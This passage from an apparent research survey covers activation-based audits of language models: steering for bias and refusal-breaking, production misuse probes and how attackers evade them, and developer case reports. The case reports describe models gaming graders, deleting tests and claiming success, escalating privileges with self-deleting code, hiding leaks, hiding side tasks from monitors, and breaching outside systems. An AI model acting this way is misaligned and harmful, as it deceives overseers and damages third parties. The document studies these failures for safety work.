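| Ministral 8B | −1.2 | −2.9 | −2.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | −1.3 | −0.9 | −1.2 |
| Fin-Llama3 8B | +1.1 | −1.8 | −3.7 |

The middle column is a check on the steering result. Cyberey and colleagues replaced the stated gender in the loan applications with first names that American parents give almost exclusively to girls or to boys. Steering gave a bias of the same sign as this test for all four models. Stating the gender gave the opposite sign for Fin-Llama3, a model adapted for finance, and a much smaller bias for Llama. Signs are easier to compare than sizes, since steering gives a slope and the prompt tests give a difference between groups. The result with names depends heavily on which names the auditor picks. When the test used all names that were at least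 about 90% male or female, Llama's bias was only −1.3.

In this case, steering revealed a dependence that the obvious prompt test had mostly missed and a better prompt test could confirm. To check whether steering disturbed anything else, Cyberey and colleagues measured what share of the variation in predictions came from each of the most important other factors, such as credit history. Steering changed these shares by at most 0.01, compared with 0.02 for stating the gender and 0.07 for adding names.

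The results for criminal judgments are harder to interpret. Saul-7B, a model trained on legal texts, convicted 2.9 points more often when the defendant's words were in African American dialect, but 14.7 points less often when the prompt called the speaker black. Steering towards the model's representation of black people increased convictions, with a slope of 19.7 for a vector built from dialect and 4.6 for one built from other writing. A model may well react differently to a stated race and to a dialect, in which case both prompt results describe real behaviour, though Cyberey and colleagues take the conflict between them as a sign that prompt tests are unreliable. The other three models convicted black speakers slightly less often in the dialect test, while steering suggested they would convict them more often. The test with names, which supported the steering results on credit scoring,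 did not cover criminal judgments, so the slope of 19.7 is not yet good evidence about how Saul-7B treats real defendants.

These findings are compatible with Goyal and colleagues' result that internals add little to estimating a fairness gap, because a fairness gap and a sensitivity score measure different things. The gap describes the decisions a particular population receives, while the sensitivity score describes how decisions would change if only the model's representation of gender changed. A lender's model might show a gap without any sensitivity to gender if it approves more men only because the men in the sample earn more. A model might also be highly sensitive to gender but show no gap in a test where the applications contain few clues to the applicant's gender.

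Goyal and colleagues' classifiers also received group membership as a labelled input, whereas a language model can infer gender from almost any detail. A regulator who wants to know whether approval rates differ should collect more decisions. Steering can help show whether gender influences those decisions, preferably followed by a test with names or other realistic clues.

### Resistance to steering

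Auditors can also use steering to measure how easily a change in activations overrides a model's refusals. *Breaking Bad* reports an audit of eight open-weight models from the Llama, GPT-oss, Qwen and Phi families. The researchers used two methods to steer each model towards unsafe behaviour, and searched for the most effective steering strengths. A language model then judged the steered models' replies to harmful requests.

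A version of Llama 3.3 70B compressed to 4 bits gave harmful answers in up to 91% of cases with one method and 83% with the other. GPT-oss-120B, OpenAI's larger open-weight model, resisted both. In the Qwen and Phi families, the small models mostly had lower rates of harmful answers than the large ones. This doesn't necessarily make them safer, because a model with 0.6 billion parameters might lose coherence under steering before it can produce a useful harmful answer.

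A user who can only type cannot add a vector to the activations. The 91% shows that Llama can still produce harmful answers and that the right internal change can overcome its refusals, but not that any prompt has the same effect. However, Cyberey and colleagues cite Che, Casper and others (2025), who found that attacks on activations and weights help predict a model's worst-case vulnerability to typed attacks. A high rate under steering is therefore a good reason to red-team a model more thoroughly, but it is not an estimate of how often users will succeed.

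Steering is also a threat in itself for open-weight models, because anyone who downloads the weights can do it. GPT-oss-120B's result is reassuring only for the two methods tested. Someone with the weights could try another method or fine-tune the model to stop refusing.

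## Activation monitoring in working services

Running a language model already produces its activations, so a company can apply a probe to every conversation with little extra computation. Published tests of this approach vary in how closely they match real use. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, ran Anthropic's system on a month of real Claude traffic. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, write that their findings informed probes Google has since deployed, but their error rates all come from test sets. Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, tested a probe from Reflection AI for speed on a running server and for accuracy on recorded conversations.

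| System | Measured on real traffic or a running server | Measured on test sets or by red teams |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers++ | Share of traffic escalated and refused, computing cost | Resistance to attacks |
| Google's Gemini probes | No published figures | Missed attacks, false alarms, cost ratios |
| Reflection AI's cyber probe | Speed under a benchmark load | Detection and false alarms |

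### Two-stage monitoring

Having a second, similarly capable language model read every conversation can double the cost of a service. Probes are much cheaper. In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues at Anthropic found that a linear probe performed about as well as a separate classifier 2% the size of the monitored model, while adding almost no computation.

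A probe that uses so little computation is rarely accurate enough to block users by itself. Many services therefore screen everything with the probe and have a text monitor check whatever the probe flags. The probe's threshold can be low, because a false alarm uses some extra computation but doesn't interrupt anyone.

Constitutional Classifiers++ works this way to stop Claude from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The probe reads the activations from every layer at each token while Claude writes. Training it is awkward because the labels apply to whole exchanges. A harmful exchange and a harmless one may begin with the same words, and ordinary training would push the score for that shared opening towards 50%. Cunningham and colleagues solve this by giving each token t a weight in the training error:

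$$w_t = \frac{e^{\bar z_t/\tau}}{\sum_u e^{\bar z_u/\tau}}$$

Here z̄ is the probe's raw score averaged over the last 16 tokens, and τ sets how heavily the highest scores are weighted. Tokens with low scores count for very little in training, so the probe can give the opening of a harmful exchange a low score with little penalty. In a harmless exchange, a confident false alarm gets a large weight, so training corrects it strongly. Averaging prevents a single odd token from triggering an alert.

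When the probe's score passes the threshold, the exchange goes to a text classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5. The final score is a weighted average of the probe's score (55%) and the classifier's (45%). Combining them helps because they tend to make different mistakes. On about 7,000 recorded red-teaming exchanges, the probe's scores agreed less with this classifier's than two text classifiers' scores agreed with each other.

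### One month of Claude traffic

Anthropic ran the system on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic from December 1, 2025 to January 1, 2026. This was a shadow deployment, in which the system scored real traffic but did not affect what users received. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic to a second check, and the complete system flagged 0.05% for refusal.

The 0.05% includes justified refusals, so it is an upper limit on the share of all traffic that was wrongly refused. It does not measure how many harmful requests got through.

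Cunningham and colleagues compare it with the 0.38% that an earlier version of the classifiers refused. Their own tests of several systems make the improvement look smaller:

| System | Computing cost (previous generation = 100) | Real traffic refused | Serious vulnerabilities per 100,000 attack attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation: separate checks of input and output | 100 | 0.073% | 1.9 |
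| One text classifier that reads both together | 150 | 0.038% | 0.9 |
| Small text classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 0.036% | 0.9 |
| Probe, then a text classifier | 3.5 | 0.050% | 0.5 |

The version with the probe refused slightly more traffic than the two-stage version without one. Its main advantage is that it was about 40 times cheaper than the single classifier, although some of that saving came from newer models and better serving software. The eightfold saving over the two text classifiers is a fairer measure of what the probe contributed.

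The last column comes from red-teamers who tried to get detailed answers to eight questions about weapons. A vulnerability counts as serious if one attack works on more than five of the questions. Against the version with the probe, the red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on 198,000 attempts and found one serious vulnerability. This result doesn't show that the probe made the system more robust. At the rate for the two text classifiers, 198,000 attempts would produce 1.7 serious vulnerabilities on average, and chance alone would give one or none nearly half the time. The result suggests that Anthropic made monitoring much cheaper without an obvious loss of protection.

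### Why short-text probes fail on long inputs

Google's probes check prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash for requests for help with cyberattacks. Kramár and colleagues trained most of them only on short prompts, but a Gemini user can submit up to about a million tokens, such as several complete code repositories. They tested long prompts by placing short harmful requests before, after or among large amounts of harmless code. A linear probe that averaged its scores over all tokens missed 99% of these requests, and an ordinary attention probe missed 88%.

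Mean pooling dilutes a short attack in a long prompt to almost nothing, and attention pooling may not give it enough extra weight. Suppose each harmful token gets 1,000 times the weight of a harmless one. Twenty harmful tokens would then account for 98% of the total weight in a 500-token prompt, but only 2% in a 900,000-token prompt.

A design called MultiMax uses the highest score instead of an average:

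$$f = \sum_k \max_j\,(v_k\cdot y_j)$$

Here y is the activation of token j after a small neural network has transformed it, and each v is a learned vector that can respond to a different sign of an attack. Adding harmless tokens can't lower the maximum, but false alarms on long texts are still a problem, as they usually are with a maximum. When the researchers applied MultiMax to a probe trained with attention pooling, the probe caught every long attack but flagged 44% of harmless long prompts.

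Their preferred probe calculates an attention-weighted average over every stretch of ten tokens and takes the highest result. Averaging reduces the effect of an isolated spike, and taking the highest result keeps the rest of the prompt from diluting the attack.

| Detector | Long attacks missed | Harmless long prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average of all tokens | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Attention probe | 87.9% | 0.0% |
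| Attention-trained probe with MultiMax | 0.0% | 44.0% |
| Ten-token windows (preferred probe) | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Attention probe also trained on long prompts | 1.3% | 1.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as a text monitor | 6.1% | 0.7% |

Training on long prompts also solved the problem, but it cost 22 times as much as training on short ones. Google's AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites programs to improve their score, tried about 2,500 probes and arrived at designs similar to MultiMax.

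Kramár and colleagues set two thresholds for the two-stage arrangement. The service treats a prompt as harmless if the probe's score is below the lower threshold and as harmful if it is above the upper one. Only prompts with scores in between go to a language model. In Anthropic's system, by contrast, a high probe score always leads to a second check.

Using the probe for most cases and sending about 8% to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower error than using either alone. The probe cost less than a ten-thousandth as much as a language model, and a combined system could beat Flash at about a fiftieth of its cost. The 8% and one-fiftieth figures probably come from different settings, since sending 8% of average-length prompts to Flash would cost about a twelfth as much as sending all of them. The margins of error are wide.

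The ranking also depends on how Google weighs mistakes. Compared with a missed attack, a false alarm counts ten times as much on an ordinary prompt and less than half as much on a harmless cybersecurity question. With these weights, the preferred probe's error was 2.6% and Flash's was 2.0%. An operator that gave missed attacks more weight might choose a different probe.

### Locating harm within a session

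Reflection AI uses a probe to monitor sessions in which its Beam model works as an agent, using software tools over many turns. A user might ask for help breaking into a server, get a refusal and then go back to ordinary programming. A single "harmful" label for that whole session wouldn't identify which part was harmful, and a probe trained on it might learn to flag the refusal too.

Alfano and colleagues label transcripts in chunks, each covering one request, action or explanation. A language model divides each transcript, then works through a fixed set of questions about each chunk, exploring both branches when an answer is uncertain. A chunk gets a label only if all branches lead to the same verdict. This produced more than a million labelled chunks. Unlabelled chunks still provide context during training.

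Probes trained on chunk labels located harm much better than otherwise identical probes trained on session labels. On a version of the AUROC restricted to false positive rates below 10%, where 0.5 is still guessing, chunk labels gave 0.90 for harmful requests and session labels gave 0.64. Session labels were slightly better for deciding whether a session contained any harm, at 0.958 against 0.947.

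The probe also has a memory. It reduces the 5,120 numbers of each activation to 64 features, then uses them to update a list of 128 numbers, m, that it carries from one token to the next. This kind of recurrent network is called a minGRU:

$$m_t = (1-g_t)\odot m_{t-1} + g_t\odot c_t$$

Here ⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication. Both the new content c and the gate g depend on the current token's features. Where g is close to 0, the old memory is kept, and where it is close to 1, the new content replaces it. Because the memory can retain information from earlier messages, an instruction such as "now run it" can get a high score if those messages set up an attack. Each update takes the same amount of computation regardless of how many tokens came before.

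Alfano and colleagues set the threshold so that the probe flagged at most 5% of harmless sessions in a validation set. On separate test sessions, the probe detected 93.1% of harmful chunks. Kimi K3, an open-weight model used as a text monitor and calibrated the same way, detected 72.7%. But the probe also flagged more of the harmless chunks, 10.8% compared with 7.2%. The probe's advantage was mostly in finding where harm occurred within a session, since the two were nearly equal at identifying which sessions contained harm, at 94.1% and 92.6%.

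The comparison somewhat favours the probe. The same procedure labelled its training data and the test, so the probe had a million examples of how that procedure labels difficult cases. Kimi K3 received only a written policy and had to give a score in a single call. But the labels may overstate the probe's false alarms. It flagged 21% of the chunks labelled harmless in harmful sessions, but only 0.8% of those in completely harmless sessions. When the researchers read the flagged chunks from harmful sessions, many seemed to contain harm that the labels had missed.

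An alert also has to come early enough to be useful. The first alert came during the first harmful chunk in 1,586 of the 2,828 harmful test sessions, before it in 279 and after it in 795. The remaining 168 sessions had no alert.

To measure the effect on speed, the researchers ran Beam on four GPUs under a benchmark load and held back each token until the probe had scored it. With 64 simultaneous users, total output fell by 0.6% when the probe ran on a fifth GPU. When the probe shared one of the four GPUs, output fell by 4.8%, and the median wait for the first token rose from 288 to 385 milliseconds. However, an extra GPU is a lot of hardware for a classifier with 350,000 parameters, and adding it reduced output per GPU by about 20%. Sharing would be cheaper for a service that can accept the delay.

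### How many alerts are real

Suppose one conversation in 1,000 is harmful, and a monitor detects 93% of harmful conversations and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones. Among 100,000 conversations there would be:

- 100 harmful conversations, of which the monitor flags 93;
- 99,900 harmless conversations, of which it flags 4,995.

Only 93 of the 5,088 alerts are real, or 1.8%.

This calculation is illustrative, not an estimate for Reflection AI's service. The one in 1,000 is an assumption, and the 5% comes from a validation set that the researchers deliberately filled with difficult harmless cases, such as legitimate security work. On 3,217 ordinary coding sessions, the same threshold flagged 0.56%. At that rate, the example would have about 560 false alarms, and 14% of alerts would be real. The text monitors flagged at most 0.09% of the same sessions, but they judged each session as a whole,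 whereas the probe could raise an alarm at any token.

A second stage improves these figures. If a text monitor confirms 90% of the real alerts and 2% of the false ones, the 5,088 alerts shrink to about 84 real and 100 false. The 2% has to hold for conversations the probe has already flagged. These are harder to classify than average, so using the text monitor's false positive rate on ordinary traffic would underestimate the false alerts. The second stage adds little if it makes the same mistakes as the first, so it is useful that Anthropic's probe and text classifier make different ones.

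### Attackers who adapt

Kramár and colleagues acknowledge that their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defence, and cite research suggesting that doing so may be impossible. In one test, Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote harmful requests as parts of a story. The preferred probe missed 42% of them, and Gemini 2.5 Flash, acting as a text monitor, missed 21%. Adding Flash as a second stage would therefore help only partly, and only with requests that the probe scored high enough to pass on.

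Reflection AI's probe detected most of the recorded attacks that had succeeded against Beam. Shade, an automated attacker from the security company Gray Swan, had succeeded in 1,282 of 15,507 attempts, or 8.27%. When Alfano and colleagues replayed the successful attacks, only 0.56% of all attempts would have succeeded without triggering an alert by the end of the response. Still, for 16 of the 88 harmful goals, at least one successful attack went undetected. Shade also received no feedback from the probe, and an attacker who could see which attempts triggered it would presumably do better.

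Anthropic's red-teaming is stronger evidence because people were attacking the complete system and could change tactics when an attempt failed. None of them found a universal attack, meaning one that got detailed answers to all eight questions. Nobody found one against the earlier system with two text classifiers either, until experts outside the bounty programme did so with a lot of effort and automated tools. A bounty programme that finds no universal attack is good evidence that a system resists attackers with similar skill and time, but weaker evidence that it resists better-equipped ones.

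### Monitors for reward hacking

Probes can also monitor a model's own misconduct. In reward hacking, a model scores well on a task without doing what the developer wanted, for example by finding the answer key. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) reports reward hacking in 50 to 96% of runs across three open-weight models (Kimi K3, GLM 5.2 and Qwen 3.8 Max) and three common tests of agents. These tests don't measure how often it happens in ordinary use. The examples range from copying a remembered solution to reasoning about hidden tests, so the figures include behaviour much milder than breaking into a server.

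Goodfire computed the difference in means between activations from simple, artificial examples of code. To find out what this direction represented, the researchers looked for the internet passages that activated it most. One described computer makers who design machines to do well on a speed test rather than in normal use. Another described an image model that hid information in its output to recover later. Neither passage is about an agent completing a coding task, which makes it less likely that the direction only picks up some feature of the original examples. The evidence is still correlational, and these passages are not enough to justify the word "know" in the title.

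Goodfire also reports that its probes catch cases missed by monitors that read the model's written reasoning, and that the probes generalize well beyond their training data. The company sells interpretability tools, so it has a commercial interest in these results. Independent tests on other models would make the results more convincing.

Base rates are much less of a problem for this use. If half of all runs contain reward hacking, and a monitor catches 93% of them and falsely flags 5% of the rest, 95% of its alerts would be correct. A developer could pause suspicious training runs, or use the alerts to find tasks that are impossible or easy to cheat on and fix them before training continues.

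Some developers also monitor agents that their own staff use. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a system for internal traffic that starts with activation probes, followed by a model-based reviewer, an investigative agent, an automated investigation and a human response.

### What an auditor can learn from a monitor

If a service stores its probe's scores, an auditor can study how the model behaves with real users instead of relying on invented prompts. Reading a random sample of alerts lets the auditor estimate what share are correct. Estimating how much harm the monitor misses is harder. Suppose again that one conversation in 1,000 is harmful, and that an auditor reads 3,000 random conversations without alerts and finds no harm. By the rule of three, up to one in 1,000 of the unflagged conversations could still be harmful, so the monitor could be missing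 nearly all the harmful ones. The auditor can estimate the misses more efficiently by reading many conversations that scored just below the threshold and fewer with very low scores, then correcting for the uneven sampling.

The auditor also needs to know the monitor's threshold and when it changed, because the threshold affects how much harmful content the monitor catches. Reflection AI's probe caught 93.1% of harmful chunks at one setting, but only 65.0% at a stricter one meant to flag at most 1% of harmless validation sessions.

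A threshold may behave differently in service than in testing. Anthropic set the previous generation and the single text classifier to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a collection of chatbot conversations, but they refused 0.073% and 0.038% of real traffic, respectively. Reflection AI's 5% threshold flagged 6.9% of harmless sessions in its recorded deployment data, 9.6% of those from the data vendor Handshake, and 19% of those from Gray Swan, though the Gray Swan figure has a large margin of error.

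Error rates can also drift after deployment. If the share of flagged conversations doubles in a month, there may be more misuse, or the service may have gained customers who do legitimate security work. A model update could also be the cause, because the probe learned from the old model's activations and may score the new model's differently. An auditor can check for this by running a fixed set of labelled transcripts through both versions of the model. If the scores haven't changed, a change in traffic is the more likely cause.

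A probe can perform worse on kinds of traffic missing from its training data. When Alfano and colleagues trained their probe only on attacks from their own automated red team, it scored 0.70 on sessions from deployment and outside vendors, measured by the same restricted AUROC. When they trained it on a similar number of chunks drawn from all these sources, it scored 0.84. An auditor should therefore ask where the training data came from and compare it with how customers use the service.

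Auditors cannot rely on monitoring to find a fault that no probe has been trained to detect. Anthropic's system looks for help with certain weapons, and Google's and Reflection AI's probes look for cyberattacks. None of them is designed to detect an assistant that lies about bank fees or a credit model that treats women differently, so an auditor could not rule out these faults from months of clean logs. Google's probes read only the user's prompt, so they would also miss a harmful answer to an innocent question. Reflection AI hopes to develop probes that users can direct to a new behaviour with a written instruction, but someone would still have to think of the behaviour first.

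The monitors for cyber misuse and weapons also assume that the user is the adversary. Alfano and colleagues leave open whether their probe would work on a model that was trying to evade it. They are particularly unsure if developers use the probe's scores in training, because the model could then learn to avoid detection without changing its behaviour.

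## Case reports from developers' audits and incident investigations

Developers also read activations to investigate frontier models in which nobody has planted a fault. Most published cases come from Anthropic, which reports them in system cards (the documents that accompany new models) and in accounts of particular incidents. Because there is no planted fault to check a finding against, it can be judged only by the independent evidence for it.

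### Two odd behaviours in Claude Opus 4.6

Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes replied in Russian, Arabic or another language to a prompt written entirely in English. During the pre-release audit, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues applied their natural language autoencoder, which describes activations in sentences, to a transcript with a Russian reply. The descriptions referred to Russian before the user mentioned vodka, and the model still replied in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne", which suggests that the word did not cause the switch.

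In five such transcripts, each with a different language, the language of the eventual reply appeared in the descriptions well before the reply began. Other foreign languages hardly ever appeared, so the explainer was not just naming languages at random. The model seemed to persistently represent the user as someone who was not really an English speaker. The researchers guessed that it had learned this from faulty training examples, in which someone had translated a foreign prompt into English but left the response in the original language. They then searched the training data and found examples of this kind.

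This is probably the best-supported finding in these case reports, because the training data is evidence that doesn't depend on interpreting activations. The data still doesn't prove that the faulty examples caused the behaviour. Retraining the model without them would test that.

The other behaviour, found in an automated red-teaming audit, was that Opus 4.6 sometimes ignored a tool's output when the result was wrong or surprising. In one test, a user asked the model to solve an arithmetic problem with a code tool. The correct answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 and never mentioned the conflict, although its instructions were to report results accurately.

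The descriptions suggested that the model had computed 491 before it called the tool and then relied on its own answer. To check this, the researchers used an attribution graph, which estimates how much each sparse autoencoder (SAE) feature contributed to an output. Features for numbers ending in 91 were active while the model processed the problem, and they outweighed a feature for the tool's 92.

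The graph supports this account of where the answer came from. It gives less support to the further conclusion that the model was not planning to deceive anyone. The researchers concluded this because the descriptions mentioned deception only at the token where the model gave its answer, not before, but an explainer's failure to mention something is weak evidence that it is absent.

Ordinary testing revealed both behaviours, and activations helped to explain them. In the case of the language switching, the developer also learned from the explanation which training data to look at.

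### Searching training transcripts for extreme features

Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 to only a few partners because of its hacking ability. The company's *System Card* (2026) for the model describes a more systematic search, in which researchers used SAE features during training to find transcripts that deserved a closer look.

They began with a list of concepts that included reward hacking, unsafe behaviour, deception, evaluation awareness and distress. An automated pipeline produced pairs of examples for each concept, which the researchers used to identify the matching SAE features. They also added features that had stood out in earlier investigations. Every so often they sampled transcripts from the later stages of training and flagged any in which

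$$\max_t f_i(t) > q_i$$

Here f is the strength of feature i at token t, and q is a threshold that only 1% of transcripts in a calibration set exceed. Claude then sorted the flagged transcripts into groups and discarded those in which the feature was active for a mundane reason, such as a story with a deceitful character. After another round of filtering, people read the transcripts in the most worrying groups.

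The later steps matter because the thresholds alone would flag many harmless transcripts. If the list had 100 features that varied independently, 63% of the calibration transcripts would exceed at least one threshold.

In one flagged transcript, a feature labelled "strategic manipulation" was active while the model searched the file system for its grading criteria, which it eventually found. In another, the model could not complete a browser task with the tools it had, so it opened the application finder and used it to run shell commands. Features for security bypass and stealthy investigation were active while it did this.

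In a less dramatic case that may be the most useful, the model had to delete some files but had no tool for deleting them because of a bug. It emptied the files instead, and a feature for guilt over moral wrongdoing was active as it considered doing so. The result was a valid solution, so a check of the final output would have passed it. Anthropic was concerned that training on such an episode might teach the model to ignore restrictions that it internally represents as moral ones.

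Anthropic sometimes fixed problems that this search uncovered, but never used the features as a training signal, because doing so might have taught the model to keep them inactive. The account doesn't include the number of flagged transcripts that were false alarms, or a comparison with a text monitor run on the same transcripts. It shows that SAE features can help people find interesting cases, but not how many cases they miss or whether a cheaper method would have found the same ones.

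### Cover-ups and hidden reasoning about graders

Anthropic found a few cases in which an earlier version of Mythos Preview broke a rule and then obscured what it had done, but has not seen this in the final version. In one case, the model lacked permission to edit some files, so it inserted code into a configuration file that would run with higher privileges, and designed the code to delete itself afterwards. The model wrote in a code comment that the deletion was to keep later file comparisons tidy, which Anthropic accepts is technically plausible. However, features for strategic manipulation were active during the deletion, which the activation explainer described as "cleanup to avoid detection".

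In another case, the model had instructions not to read database records that contained the answer to its task. It ran a search that was too broad, and the results included the answer. The model submitted this answer without disclosing the leak, and widened the confidence interval so that it would look "tight but not implausibly tight". That phrase appeared in the model's reasoning, so a text monitor could have caught the cover-up. Activations mainly helped investigate whether the original search was deliberate. No worrying features were active when the model wrote the query, which suggests an accident, though this again relies on the absence of a signal.

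Two training transcripts are more interesting because the written reasoning never mentioned a grader. In one, the user had forbidden macros. The model used one anyway and added an unused variable, "No_macro_used", set to true. The explainer described this as a signal to potential checkers and a trick to hide the model's intent. In the other, the model had to fix five failing tests without changing any test files. Its fix broke another test, so it deleted that test's file and reported success without mentioning the deletion. The explainer's descriptions of about 10% of the tokens referred to a grader, and they included a worry about being penalised for deleting tests.

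SAE features partly supported the explainer's account in the second case. A feature for knowingly breaking rules was active during the deletion, but the researchers found none for awareness of a grader. They suspect that the SAE was too small to have learned one, and trust the explainer because it mentioned grading so often. They may be right, but the system prompt had told the model that most of its reward came from fixing the tests, so the activations would contain some information about grading whether or not it influenced the decision to delete the file. Anthropic did not test for a causal effect in either case.

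### Steering and reckless actions

The researchers did test possible causes of the destructive actions that earlier versions of Mythos Preview sometimes took without authorisation, such as deleting files or changing a live database in response to a question. They cut real transcripts off just before such an action and had the model continue, with and without steering.

The model took destructive actions more often when steered towards calm, positive emotions, and less often when steered towards frustration, paranoia, or a careful or perfectionist personality. It seems to act more safely when it stops to deliberate, and steering with positive emotion vectors made it deliberate less. Even without steering, these vectors were on average more active before destructive actions than before harmless pauses for thought.

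The results for a feature labelled "unsafe and risky code" show that a feature's label can be a poor guide to the effects of steering it. In one session, the model had searched a running program's memory for login credentials. Suppressing the feature made this less likely, as expected, because the model used ordinary means instead. But strengthening the feature also made it less likely, because the model more often recognised the task as unsafe and refused. In some other settings, a moderate increase in a feature of this kind made misconduct more likely, while a larger increase prevented it. Developers can still monitor such a feature as a warning sign, but they can't assume that suppressing it makes a model safer.

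Anthropic also reports trying, mostly without success, to trace an increase in cheating on tasks and overeager behaviour over the later stages of training to particular internal representations. This was difficult partly because a feature's effect on behaviour often changed during training. In some cases a simple text search of the training data worked better and found examples that had directly reinforced the behaviour.

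### How often models recognise a test

The biggest change that reading activations has made to the interpretation of red-team results concerns evaluation awareness, because a transcript shows that awareness only when the model mentions it.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues applied their measure of test awareness to Opus 4.6 on 16 of Anthropic's evaluations. The measure checks the descriptions of 50 sampled tokens for mentions of a test. It flagged more than 5% of transcripts on 10 of the 16 evaluations, and on 7 of those 10 the model itself never mentioned a test. For comparison, it flagged 2 of 50 transcripts from Anthropic's internal use of Claude Code, its coding agent. Both were conversations about designing evaluations.

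Nobody can directly observe whether a model suspects a test, so the researchers checked whether the measure changed in the expected direction. Steering the model towards awareness of being tested raised the measure on all six evaluations they tried, and steering away lowered it. When they rewrote prompts from 11 evaluations to sound more like real users, the measure fell or stayed the same, although several of the differences could have been noise. These checks make the measure useful for comparing evaluations, but it still isn't a calibrated estimate, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues warn against interpreting 20% as the rate at which the model believes it is being tested.

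For Mythos Preview, Anthropic examined conversations from its automated behavioural audits, after removing those that openly mentioned testing or monitoring. It applied the explainer at the token just before each model reply. The results depend heavily on what is counted.

| What Anthropic counted | Result |
|---|---|
| Turns in behavioural audits | 7.6% showed awareness, mostly unspoken; 9.4% were ambiguous; 83.0% showed none |
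| Separate conversations within an audit | 71.3% showed no unspoken awareness |
| Whole audit transcripts | A majority contained some hidden awareness |
| About 2,700 turns from internal Claude Code use | 0.3% showed hidden awareness; the model never mentioned a test |

Models can show evaluation awareness in a small share of turns but a large share of transcripts. If every turn had an independent 7.6% chance of showing awareness, a nine-turn transcript would have a 51% chance of containing at least one such turn. Real turns are not independent, and Anthropic notes that some audits end with a debriefing that discusses evaluation more openly, which inflates the figure for whole transcripts.

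The 0.3% figure is reassuring about the method, but ordinary coding is an easy comparison. Audits often involve dramatic situations, such as a threatened shutdown, and Anthropic accepts that false signs of awareness might be more common in real high-stakes situations. A separate probe for evaluation awareness was noisy and agreed only weakly with the explainer, so Anthropic chose its individual examples from transcripts that both methods flagged. In one of these, the model refused to help buy highly enriched uranium and wrote about the dangers of nuclear proliferation, while the explainer described the conversation as a safety evaluation.

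### Suppressing evaluation awareness

To find out whether awareness of being tested affected behaviour, Anthropic suppressed it in an earlier version of Mythos Preview and reran the audits. The researchers built three steering vectors from matched pairs of prompts. The first contrasted agents that recognise a test with agents that don't, the second contrasted monitored with unmonitored output, and the third contrasted agents that behave differently when observed with agents that don't. They subtracted each vector at every layer, at a strength low enough to keep the output coherent. As controls, they used vectors from pairs of sentences unrelated to safety, such as a train arriving at a station and a train leaving it.

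The model less often mentioned that it was being tested, and its average score for misaligned behaviour rose moderately. The largest increase was in cooperation with users who wanted help with something harmful. Effects on deception were small, and no transcript scored above 4 out of 10 for it. Power-seeking and self-preservation hardly changed.

So the original audits probably made the model look somewhat better than it was, mainly at refusing misuse. Another explanation is that the vectors contain some general suspicion of the user, and removing it made the model more trusting whether or not it recognised a test. The train vectors can't rule this out, because they contain no suspicion. A vector for wariness towards strangers would be a better control.

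Anthropic also notes that the steered model still behaved better than Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 did without steering. The older models presumably recognised some tests too, so this comparison favours the new model less than it might seem to. Comparing all three with awareness suppressed would be fairer.

### Later models and other developers

Hidden awareness has become more important because models can do more without writing it down. In one test of Mythos Preview, models had to complete a harmful side task without raising the suspicion of a monitor that could read their reasoning. Mythos Preview succeeded in 4 to 5% of attempts, compared with 0 to 3% for Opus 4.6. When allowed to reason at length, Opus 4.6 tended to mention the side task and get caught, while Mythos Preview kept its written reasoning on the main task.

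According to Anthropic, the system card for Claude Mythos 5, a later model, provides further evidence that models don't write down everything they are thinking. Lindsey sees the same trend in Claude Mythos 5.2 and adds that OpenAI found the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol.

In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reports that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. This figure can't be compared directly with the 7.6% of turns for Mythos Preview because the models, scenarios and units differ. With so few runs free of the suspicion to use for comparison, testers need either more realistic scenarios or a way to suppress the suspicion inside the model.

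Other developers have published less of this kind of work. OpenAI's and Google's accounts of their activation probes describe systems for monitoring traffic, but don't cover what the companies found inside a particular model before release. OpenAI's findings on GPT-6 Astra concern how much the model's written reasoning reveals. Almost all the evidence about what activation audits find in frontier models therefore comes from one company and one family of models.

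### Anthropic's inquiry into its cybersecurity incidents

In *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 30, 2026), Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations during capture-the-flag exercises, in which the model has to retrieve a hidden piece of data from a target machine. The models were told in their prompts that there was no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it open. In a fuller assessment on September 9, Anthropic added a fourth incident and revised its view of the others.

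In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the main public source of Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and one of them leaked credentials that the model used to get into a security company's database. The model repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation, and in July Anthropic took this as evidence that the model believed it was in one. By September Anthropic regretted making such a strong claim "based solely on what Claude said it believed".

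The inquiry tested the model's claim in several ways:

- The researchers reran the model from various points in the transcript after changing the evidence. Making it clearer that the internet was real made the model more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but it still attacked. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.
- They showed individual tool outputs to fresh copies of Mythos 5. Without the rest of the transcript, these copies were much more likely to recognise a real system.
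- They asked the model follow-up questions. Its answers were inconsistent, and it admitted possible harm more readily when told that no outside observer would see the answer.
- They examined its activations, which "weakly suggested" that some of its statements were inconsistent with its internal state, or more confident than it.

Anthropic concluded that the model's reasoning was biased towards continuing the task, and that it was reckless. The first two tests provide most of the evidence for this conclusion, and both require only running the model on altered text. The activations add a little more evidence. They also added a little in the case of an internal research model that had broken into other companies' systems, where Anthropic again describes the evidence from activations as weak.

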